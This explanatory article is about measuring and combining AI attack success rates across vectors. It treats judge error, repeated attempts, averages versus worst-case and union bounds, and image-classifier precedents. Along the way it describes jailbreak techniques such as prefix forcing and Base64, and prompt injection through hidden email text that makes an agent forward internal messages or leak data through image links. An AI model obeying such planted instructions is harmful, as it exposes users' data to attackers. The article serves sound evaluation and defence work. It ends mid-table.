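# Combining attack success rates across many vectors into one judgment about AI system risk

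## What attack success rates measure and why they are combined

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find where it fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes it as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, that looks for flaws, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. A tester may try to talk a chatbot into giving instructions for a poison, or run a program that sends it thousands of rewordings of the same request. Traditionally, testers described what they had managed to break and how. They now often report an attack success rate as well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour.

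A thorough evaluation of one system produces many of these rates, such as one for attacks by email and another for attacks through web pages. The person who commissioned the evaluation normally wants to know one thing, whether the system is safe enough for some purpose. Answering that requires a rule for combining the rates, and two reasonable rules can give opposite answers from the same test results.

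### Attacks, judges and safeguards

A vector is a route by which an attacker reaches the system, such as an email that the system reads. An attack method is the technique the attacker uses on that route, such as instructions in white text on a white background. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) is a procedure for assessing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email, databases and a web browser. It too separates the technique from the place where an attacker uses it against a particular system. The same technique may work well in a support email and badly in a calendar entry, and a vector that is secure against one technique may be vulnerable to another. A 40% success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which method the testers used on which vector.

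Jailbreaks are one of two common families of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses a prompt that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Simple methods include adding a line that tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's" and rewriting the forbidden request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts the published methods into seven types. Some make only surface changes to the request, such as adding spaces or reordering words. Others steer the model toward the forbidden answer over a long conversation, or use a second language model to write and revise prompts until one works.

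In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in content that someone else's AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. NIST uses the term more broadly and calls this variety "indirect prompt injection". The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this to SQL injection, in which a database executes commands typed into an ordinary form field. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the reader to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent also reads the hidden text, and if the attack works, it forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand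 inboxes.

The judge is the person or program that decides whether each attack worked. It may be a panel of people, a script that checks whether the outside address received any mail, a program that searches the response for certain words, or another language model. In Chouldechova and colleagues' formal treatment, a judge takes the system's response and the attacker's original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Xu and colleagues point out that the judge should see the original request and not the disguised version, because the disguise can hide what the attacker was after.

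Once the judge has scored the attempts, the attack success rate is successes divided by trials, but evaluators commonly count either attempts or goals as trials. Suppose a tester has 10 goals (different things to make the system do) and makes 20 attempts at each. If four of the 200 attempts succeed, on two different goals, the attack success rate is 2% of attempts or 20% of goals. Both figures are correct, and both appear in published evaluations under the same name.

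Safeguards are the protections around a model, such as a filter that blocks an answer containing a recipe for explosives. Developers can add them at almost any stage. The defences that Xu and colleagues survey include filters that screen the prompt before the model sees it, standing safety instructions, further training, checks while the model is writing its answer, and filters on the finished text. Limiting an agent's permissions also helps, because an assistant that cannot send email outside the company cannot email customer records to a stranger. Anthropic uses probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in some settings adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Combining safeguards lowers attack success rates but does not bring them to zero. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reported that success rates for prompt injection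 fell over that year, but that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had 10 attempts.

A success rate therefore describes a whole system with its safeguards in a particular state, and can be a poor measure of the model it is reported for. Anthropic reports that 9.26% of prompt-injection attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in one set of coding tests. However, a safety classifier had diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

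### From a success rate to a risk

A risk has two ingredients, how likely something bad is and how bad it would be. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the agency wrote for information systems in general, describes risk as typically a function of the two. The simplest such function is a product:

risk = likelihood × harm

On this reckoning a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $100,000 are equal risks, at $10,000 each.

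Under the NIST guide, assessors estimate the chance that somebody starts an attack and the chance that an attack, once started, does harm, then combine the two into an overall likelihood. The first estimate needs a time frame, such as the next month or year. An attack success rate has no time frame and does not measure whether anyone will attack, so it bears only on the second estimate. Often it covers just part of that estimate, because a model that obeys a planted instruction does no harm until the rest of the system carries the instruction out.

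Van hamme and colleagues assessed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in the hands of a developer who runs a booking service and lets the agent handle support email. A malicious customer sends a message with instructions hidden in an attachment. To steal other customers' records, the attacker needs the agent to follow the instructions and the records to leave the system. With default settings, they scored the risk at 9, "very high". Putting the agent's command tool in a sandbox without network access left the score at 9, because the agent could still send email or place the data inside an image link that the developer's chat program would fetch automatically. Restricting outgoing email to approved recipients and stripping such links lowered the score to 3, "moderate". The likelihood of a successful injection stayed at "high" throughout, so a red team that measured only whether the agent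 obeyed planted instructions would have reported the same rate before and after these restrictions. The scores are expert ratings on coarse scales, not measured frequencies, so the example is better evidence that the risk depends on both steps than of how large the risk is.

### Four decisions that call for one judgment

Xu and colleagues object that evaluations reduce security to a single success rate and overlook other properties, such as whether an attack works again on a second run or transfers to other models. Two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and require different defences. This objection is strong for researchers trying to understand jailbreaks, but weaker for someone who must make a yes-or-no decision by a deadline, because that person will combine the evidence anyway, whether by an explicit rule or by impression. A single judgment can also include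 more than one number. The NIST guide allows an assessor to state a risk as a single value or as several, one for each kind of harm.

What the summary should look like depends on who wants it, and for what. Four decisions account for much of the demand.

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and on what terms. Anthropic engages outside evaluators, whose findings feed into its launch decisions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two versions. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Before release, a developer cannot know every product that customers will build on the model or every person who will attack it. It therefore has reason to care about the worst thing that any attacker could achieve by any route,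 even a route that few products will have.

A company deciding whether to deploy the model in a given product knows which vectors the product has, what data it can access and, after a while, roughly how much hostile material arrives. The company should ignore any vector the product lacks, even one with a high success rate. It can reasonably ask for an estimate of monthly losses to weigh against the product's benefits.

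A buyer choosing between two systems may need only their ranking. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, maintains a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks collected in public competitions. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 on this benchmark and 9.2% of the time against the most robust model from another developer. Most other models fell between 24% and 53%. These gaps are large, but the competing models may or may not have had extra safeguards switched on. Published rates also differ widely between vectors, so the ranking on the whole benchmark may not match the ranking on the vectors the buyer will use.

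Finally, an engineer who wants to know whether a fix worked has to compare two measurements, and the choice of summary can change how large the improvement looks. In the coding tests of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and Anthropic ran the tests with and without its probes. The probes cut the share of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05%, a fall of nearly four fifths. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell from 31 to 18, or by about two fifths. The share of successful attempts is more relevant if the engineer expects attackers to get only one or two tries, while the number of scenarios is more relevant if they are expected to persist.

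A fix also changes what attackers do. According to the NIST guide, adversaries respond to a defence by changing their timing, target or method, and the more sophisticated ones tend to take the path of least resistance. A lower success rate on the repaired vector is an improvement for that vector, but whether the whole system is safer depends on how easily attackers can succeed through the others.

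### An example: an assistant that can leak customer records

The arithmetic of combining rates is easier to follow on a small case. All the figures in this one are invented.

A company gives its staff an office assistant built on a language model. The assistant can look up customer records. It also reads email, opens shared documents, visits web pages, and exchanges data with other firms' software through a third-party connector. An attacker who wants the customer records can plant instructions in any of these four vectors.

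| Vector | Injection success rate (single attempt) | Attacker's cost per attempt | Hostile items met per month | Records lost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.5% | $0.01 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Shared document | 1% | $1 | 20 | 1 |
| Web page | 2% | $5 | 200 | 1 |
| Third-party connector | 8% | $2,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

Each hostile item counts as one attempt, and 0.1 items per month means one item every ten months on average. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant follows the planted instruction. Records are lost only if the data then leaves the company, which happens after half of successful injections on every vector. The last column gives the number of records lost when both steps succeed.

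The columns rank the vectors differently. The connector has the highest success rate, sixteen times that of email, and a successful attack there causes by far the largest loss. It is also the most expensive vector to attack, and the assistant rarely encounters a hostile item there. Email has the lowest success rate, but each attempt costs a cent and two thousand arrive every month. Web pages fall between email and the connector on success rate, cost and number of hostile items. If the company can afford to secure only one vector this year, which matters most?

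## Making the rates comparable

The office assistant's injection success rates run from 0.5% for email to 8% for the third-party connector. The company can rank the vectors by these rates only if the rates measure the same thing. If testers made ten attempts at each goal through the connector and one through email, much of the gap could come from the extra attempts. Much of it could also come from scoring, if only the connector's testers counted a half-hearted refusal as a success.

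Chouldechova and colleagues set out conditions under which evaluators can meaningfully compare success rates. They don't discuss combining rates, but that requires at least the same conditions. Picking the highest rate involves comparing them, and averaging treats a percentage point on one vector as equal to a percentage point on another.

### What a success rate estimates

The same problem arises with survival rates in medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the standard one survive for three. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, and enrolling more patients would not make them comparable.

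An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of an underlying quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. To define it, evaluators need a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion *s*, which says which responses to a request count as undesirable;
- a goal distribution *D*, which says what attackers want from the system and how often they want each thing;
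- conditions *C*, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

For an attacker with one attempt per goal, the quantity is

α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

where P is a harmful request and L(P) is the system's response to it. In words, α is the chance that an attack on a randomly chosen goal produces a response that meets the criterion. Testers can't observe *s* or *D* directly. They use a judge in place of *s* and a list of test prompts in place of *D*.

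Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival, for example, do not meet this condition. Measurement validity requires that the measured rates accurately estimate those quantities.

Rates can be comparable without identical procedures. To measure toxic speech in Canada, researchers need one definition but separate procedures for English and French. Similarly, testers have to plant instructions differently in an email and in data from a connector, but they should apply the same definition of success to both. Even when the procedures are identical, the comparison can be unfair. If a developer trains a new model on the benchmark that testers used for the old one, the two scores no longer measure the same thing.

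### Goals that are not harmful, or not equally hard

Test prompts can poorly represent what attackers want. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for an evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods. Without any jailbreak, the prompts succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the time in some categories. These rates make the models look less safe than they are, because some of the prompts are not clearly harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden rather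 than asking it to do so.

A higher success rate for one category of harm than for another may mean only that its prompts were easier. Testers can avoid this problem by sampling both sets of prompts from what real users send, because the rates then describe how often the system misbehaves in practice.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found large differences of this kind with prompt injection. Its *Technical Blog* (2025) describes five tasks that testers tried to make an agent carry out. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was emailing the user's five largest files to the attacker, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often and others far less. If the office assistant's email testers had used the harmless task and its connector testers the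 ransom task, a reader could learn little about the vectors from the two rates. Testers should use the same tasks on every vector wherever they can.

### Attempts, access and effort

Chouldechova and colleagues' clearest case of mismatched conditions comes from a paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two jailbreak methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89, while the established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), had a rate of 0.31. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. The testers ran this search for 500 steps and then sampled one answer. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per goal, and counted the attack as successful if the most harmful-looking answer was judged a success. With that many answers,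 a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The two rates therefore don't show which method is better. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the strings GCG produced during its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat, with the randomness of its answers turned up. When they sampled 50 answers to each prompt, at least one succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others less than 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, and since many of the prompts were harmless, the 83% isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. But it does show that anyone reporting the best of 50 attempts should first check what plain repetition achieves.

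Some researchers instead count an attack on a goal as successful only if all *k* attempts succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this definition because it studies how reliably an attack works. Under this definition, the rate falls as attempts increase. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts give a rate of 97% when one success is enough and 3% when all five must succeed.

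The attacker's skill can matter as much as the number of attempts. When CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in development. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports a similar jump in tests where the model operates a computer through its screen. Against the same model with no added safeguards, an older automated attacker succeeded in 0.29% of single attempts and a stronger replacement in 20.0%.

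Attacks also require different levels of access to the model. GCG needs the model's weights, which an outsider attacking a commercial assistant normally lacks. That attacker can develop an attack on an open model and hope it transfers, but a success rate measured with full access will usually overstate what they can do. Attacks also look stronger when testers score them on the same prompts they used to tune them.

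Finally, the system has to be in the same state for each measurement. In the Opus 4.6 computer-use tests, Anthropic's safeguards cut the single-attempt success rate from 17.8% to 9.7% when the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. Much smaller changes also matter. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against one Llama model under several reasonable setups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on message formatting, character filtering and numerical precision. Leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered it to 47%.

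### From one attempt to many

If one test allowed a single attempt and another allowed a hundred, it is tempting to convert between them with a formula. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a given goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and checked it against jailbreak data for 159 harmful prompts. The result described each prompt well but not the average over prompts, which rose much more slowly because a few prompts had a tiny chance of success and took a very long time to succeed.

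The office assistant's 2% success rate on web pages shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the testers measured it over fifty goals, such as fifty different kinds of customer data. The same 2% could arise in several ways:

| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has p = 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Ten goals have p = 10%, forty never fall | 2% | 13% | 20% |
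| One goal always falls, forty-nine never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

An attacker with 100 attempts at each goal would reach 87% of the goals in the top row and 2% in the bottom row, although the single-attempt rates are identical. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^K rises steeply at first and then flattens, so spreading the same average unevenly over the goals can only lower the result. If attempts are independent, the rate after K attempts lies between the single-attempt average (the bottom row) and the formula's value for that average (the top row).

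The system card for Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, allows a check on real data because it gives success rates for computer-use attacks at both 1 and 200 attempts. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, the attacker succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts. If every goal had been equally vulnerable, the chance of all 200 attempts at a goal failing would have been 0.822^200, or less than one in a quadrillion, and the attacker would have reached practically every goal. Instead, it reached 78.6% of them. All the 200-attempt figures in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals and the attacker failed to reach three. For equally vulnerable goals to produce 78.6%, the single-attempt rate would have to be about 0.8%. CAISI's five tasks followed the same pattern, with the average success rate rising from 57% to only 80% after 25 attempts.

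Whether a new model looks like an improvement can also depend on the number of attempts. Under the same conditions, single attempts succeeded 28.0% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6, but after 200 attempts, attackers had achieved 78.6% of their goals against both models.

With results for each goal, evaluators can do better than the simple formula. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts at each of 159 goals and tried to predict the success rate after 1,000. They assumed that the goals' individual success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and fitted it to the number of successes on each goal. The prediction from *n* attempts to a larger number *N* is then approximately

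rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^a

where *a* comes from the fit. A small *a* means that many goals have a success chance close to zero, so the remaining ones fall slowly. This method missed the true rate by 1.66 percentage points on average. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^K to each goal's measured rate missed by 12.04 points. One reason is that a goal with no successes in the first 100 attempts gets p = 0, and the formula then predicts that it will never fall.

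Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks depends on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random changes to letters and capitals on the first attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for the suffix model. The same could happen with vectors, so a ranking at one attempt is poor evidence of which vector is weakest against a persistent attacker.

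All these calculations assume that attempts at the same goal are independent. The attacker in the Opus 4.6 tests refined its attack as it went along, as a real one would. An attacker can do better than the formula predicts by learning from failures, and will do worse if it keeps repeating a bad idea.

### When the judge is wrong

Two kinds of judge error distort a success rate. The judge can miss real successes, and it can count failures as successes. Let *a* be the true rate, TPR (true-positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (false-positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A fraction *a* of attempts succeed, of which the judge counts TPR, and a fraction 1 − a fail, of which it counts FPR. On average, then,

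observed = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01 scores 1,000 attempts on the office assistant's email vector, where the true rate is 0.5%. On average, it catches 4.5 of the 5 successes and wrongly counts about 10 of the 995 failures as successes. The observed rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false. On the connector, where the true rate is 8%, the same judge reports 8.1%. The connector therefore appears less than six times as easy to attack as email, when it is really sixteen times as easy.

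When events are rare, the false-positive rate causes most of the error in the measured rate, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found for automated content moderation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true rate at which the bias changes direction. The judge in the example overstates true rates below about 9% and understates those above it.

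Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which statisticians have used for medical tests since the 1970s:

a = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For email this is (1.445% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.5%. To use it, evaluators need to estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of attempts labelled by people, and the sample has to be large when rates are low. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 1,000 human-labelled failures would leave a margin of about ±0.7 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself. Having a person read every success that the judge records often takes less work. In the email test, reading about 14 transcripts would remove the false positives, and the only remaining error would be the one real success in ten that the judge missed.

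The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it then divides by a number near zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). This can happen in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks, and on average the judges did little better than chance. The labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the result applies to difficult cases, not to all responses. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some types of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

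Beyer and colleagues point out that false positives also accumulate in attacks that rely on many attempts. If a system never fails but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random, 63% of goals will show at least one "success" after 100 attempts at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on very many attempts had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Evaluators therefore have to correct for judge error in individual attempts before they count how many goals the attack achieved.

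A judge that misses most successful attacks makes the measured success rate too low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a customer transaction agent gave a rate of zero on one test set. Without independent human checks, a zero from such a judge puts no useful upper limit on the true rate.

Using the same judge everywhere can still skew a comparison, because the judge's errors may differ from one system to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports a success rate of 46% for one system, because it misses more successful attacks there, and 60% for the other, because it counts more failed attacks as successes. They also cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the choice of judge reversed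 a ranking. A rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The same problem arises across vectors, since a judge that can check whether an outside address received mail will make different errors from one that has to read a transcript. Evaluators should measure a judge's error rates separately for each vector.

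### A checklist, and what to do when rates do not match

The table below lists what evaluators should record for each vector before combining its rate with others, and how they can correct a mismatch.

| What must match | What to record | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goals | The full list, with the harm that each would do in this product | Recompute the rates on the goals that all vectors share |
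| Success criterion | A written rule for what counts, and whether one success in K attempts is enough | Re-score saved transcripts under one rule |
| Judge | True- and false-positive rates for each vector | Correct each rate, or read every recorded success |
| Attempt budget (K) | The result of every attempt, in order | Cut longer runs back to the shortest budget |
| Attacker access and effort | What the attacker could see, how long they had, and whether they tuned attacks to this system | Rerun the weaker test with the stronger attacker |
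| Safeguards and settings | Model version, system prompt, sampling settings and active safeguards | Rerun in the configuration that users will get |

Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing the success rate instead of the budget, then comparing how many attempts each attack needs to reach that rate. This works well when attacks on some vectors succeed so quickly that those vectors all score close to 100% at any large budget.

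Most of these repairs need detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave the definition of their success rate unclear, and they had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier ones lacked the necessary information. Buyers are usually worse off, because they have only what developers publish. In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gave success rates by type of environment and number of attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave only benchmark scores and Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only improvements over earlier models. No calculation can turn the OpenAI or Google figures into comparable rates, so a buyer needs to test the candidates on its own vectors or ask the developers for the missing figures.

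When two tests differ only in the number of attempts, evaluators can at least work out a range for the rate the shorter test would have reached with more attempts. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts in the computer-use tests of Opus 4.6 but only 10 in the browser tests. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, the browser attacker succeeded at least once in 2.06% of scenarios. Its rate after 200 attempts can't be lower than that, and if the twenty blocks of ten attempts are independent, it can't exceed 1 − (1 − 0.0206)^20, or 34%. That whole range lies below the 78.6% for computer use, so the browser would be the harder vector to attack if the attackers were equally strong. The system card doesn't establish that they were, since they were different programs working in different environments, and the browser rate counts only injections that the model saw.

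If a mismatch is too large to correct or bound, evaluators should leave the rate out of the combination. They can combine the rates that do match and report the others separately, with the conditions of each test. A successful attack found under unusual conditions still proves that the weakness exists, even if its success rate can't be averaged with the others.

For the office assistant, assume the testers met all six conditions. They used the same goals and the same written criterion on every vector, gave equally skilled attackers one attempt per goal, left the normal safeguards on, and corrected for the judge's errors. The difference between 0.5% for email and 8% for the connector then comes from the vectors themselves.

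## Choosing between the average, the worst case and the chance of any success

Once the rates are comparable, the company can combine them to judge how vulnerable the office assistant is as a whole. Across the four single-attempt rates, the average is 2.9%, the worst case is 8% and the chance of any success is 11.2%. Each figure is correct for a different kind of attacker behavior.

### Five rules

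The plain average adds the rates for email, shared documents, web pages and the connector, and divides by the number of vectors:

(0.5% + 1% + 2% + 8%) / 4 = 2.9%

The average success rate is the chance of success for an attacker who picks one of the four vectors at random and tries once. Few attackers behave like that, but the average is easy to compute and changes whenever any of the four rates changes.

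A weighted average multiplies each rate by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. If the weights are shares of hostile traffic, the result is the chance that a hostile item picked at random succeeds. About 90% of the hostile items that the office assistant receives are emails, so its traffic-weighted average is only 0.6%. Many evaluations report a pooled average, which is all successes divided by all attempts. This is also a weighted average, but it weights each vector by how often the testers tried it, which may be unrelated to what attackers will do.

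The highest success rate of any vector, here 8%, is the chance of success for an attacker who has one attempt and knows which vector succeeds most often. An attacker who also considers the resources each vector requires may choose a different vector.

The worst case per goal is the share of goals that at least one method achieves. To calculate it, testers need a record of which goals each method achieved. Suppose two methods each achieve three goals out of ten. The average and the highest rate are both 30%. The worst case per goal is also 30% if the methods achieve the same three goals, but it is 60% if they have no goals in common. This measure fits an attacker who tries every method on each goal, or who knows in advance which method suits each goal.

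The union is the event that at least one of several attacks succeeds. If an attacker tries each of the four vectors once and the attempts are independent, its probability follows from the formula for repeated attempts, with a different rate in each factor:

1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.92) = 11.2%

The worst case per goal also estimates a chance of any success, by counting from the records for each goal. Testers therefore need to assume that the vectors are independent only when they have just the success rates.

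### Compensation

Suppose an update to the office assistant blocks every attack through web pages and shared documents but raises the connector's rate from 8% to 11%. The average stays at 2.9% because the gains on two vectors exactly offset the loss on the third, a property called compensation. The highest rate rises to 11% and the union rises from 11.2% to 11.4%, so a company that tracked only the average would miss that its most vulnerable vector had become worse.

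The union also lets improvements on some vectors offset a worse result on another, to some extent. If the connector's rate had risen only to 9.5%, the union would have fallen to 10.0%. That fall is correct for an attacker who tries all four vectors, since two of them no longer work. The highest rate allows no such offsetting.

Testers can also lower an average without changing the system. If they add six vectors on which attacks never succeed, the office assistant's average falls from 2.9% to 1.2%. Adding any vector with a rate below the current average lowers the average. The highest rate can't fall, because the connector is still on the list, and the union can't fall either, because adding a route doesn't remove the existing ones. Similarly, adding methods can't lower the worst case per goal.

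The worst-case success rate and the chance that at least one attack succeeds can only rise as testers try more attacks, so a developer who tests thoroughly will tend to report a worse figure than one who tests little. Two systems' worst cases are comparable only if both faced the same attacks.

### When attacks are not independent

Testers rarely know whether attacks on different vectors are independent. They can still bound the union. Write p₁ to pₙ for the success rates on n vectors. Then, however the attacks are related,

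highest p ≤ probability of any success ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

with the right-hand side capped at 100%. The left-hand inequality holds because every success through the connector is also a success through some vector. The right-hand one holds because adding the rates counts an outcome twice if two attacks succeed in it, so the sum can be too high but never too low. For the office assistant the bounds are 8% and 11.5%.

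The chance that at least one attack succeeds could be as low as 8%, if the other attacks succeed only in cases where the connector attack does too, perhaps because all four exploit the same weakness. It could be as high as 11.5%, if no two attacks ever succeed in the same case. With one attempt per vector, this range is narrow enough that the company can largely ignore how the attacks overlap.

The sum of the rates is n times their plain average, which gives a chain:

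average ≤ highest rate ≤ any success ≤ n × average

A reader who has only a published average over four vectors knows that the chance of any success is between one and four times that average.

More attempts widen the range quickly. With ten attempts on each vector, all independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 69.5%. If the attempts on each vector are independent but the relation between vectors is unknown, the bounds are 56.6% and 89.3%. If attempts on the same vector may also be related, the bounds are 8% and 100%, a range too wide to be of much use. Testers who care about persistent attackers therefore have to run the repeated attempts, count the goals attackers achieve and state how many attempts they allowed.

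### Precedents from image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same choice several years earlier. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. In 2019 Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh considered attackers who could make several types of change, such as tiny changes to every pixel or larger changes to a few. They distinguished a classifier's average error over the types from its error when the attacker uses the most effective type for each image.

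Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built a standard test based on the worst case. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks, and an image counts as a failure for the classifier if any of them succeeds. They report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a higher number is better.

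They gave two reasons for combining attacks in this way. One attack may fail almost completely against a classifier while another attack works well against it, and two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. A defence by Xiao and colleagues illustrates the first reason. Its robust accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% against the four attacks taken singly. Its accuracy with no attack was also 79.3%, so the third attack achieved nothing. The four figures average 43.0%, but the defence classified only 18.5% of images correctly under all four attacks.

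The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A classifier by Zhang and Xu had an average robust accuracy of 53.7% over the four attacks, compared with 46.7% for an older one by Madry and colleagues. In the worst case, Zhang and Xu's classifier scored 36.5% and Madry's scored 44.0%. Choosing by the average would therefore favor the classifier that is weaker against an attacker who can use all four attacks.

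Croce and Hein's results also show that the independence formula can be badly wrong. Madry's classifier labels 87.1% of images correctly when nobody attacks it, and each attack alone cuts this to between 44% and 53%. If the four attacks had been independent, about 7% of images would still be labelled correctly after all of them, but the actual figure was 44.0% because the attacks succeeded on nearly the same images. This overlap is unsurprising, since all four look for the same kind of small pixel change. Attacks through email and through a connector may overlap less, but the example is a good reason not to use the independent figure as a best guess when several methods exploit one weakness.

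AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and for 13 of them the gap was more than ten percentage points. Most of this drop came from stronger attacks rather than the combining rule, since the best single attack usually did almost as well as all four together. AutoAttack became a common test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, with AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard also gives each model's best known accuracy, which matters because a later attack may succeed on images that the original four missed.

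Most of these classifiers give the same answer to the same image every time, but a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. Its worst case per goal therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed as well as on the list of attacks.

### Claude models on three vectors

In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the new Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Whether this is true depends partly on how one combines the attack success rates from different vectors.

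Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports prompt-injection tests on three vectors, which the company calls surfaces. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, and 10 attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. The first three columns below give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The other columns combine these shares. The union is the chance of at least one success if an attacker draws one scenario at random on each surface and uses all the allowed attempts on it, assuming independence.

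| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Plain average | Pooled average | Highest | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32.5% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 16.1% | 13.7% | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 17.5% | 28.6% | 7.0% | 17.7% | 10.9% | 28.6% | 45.2% |
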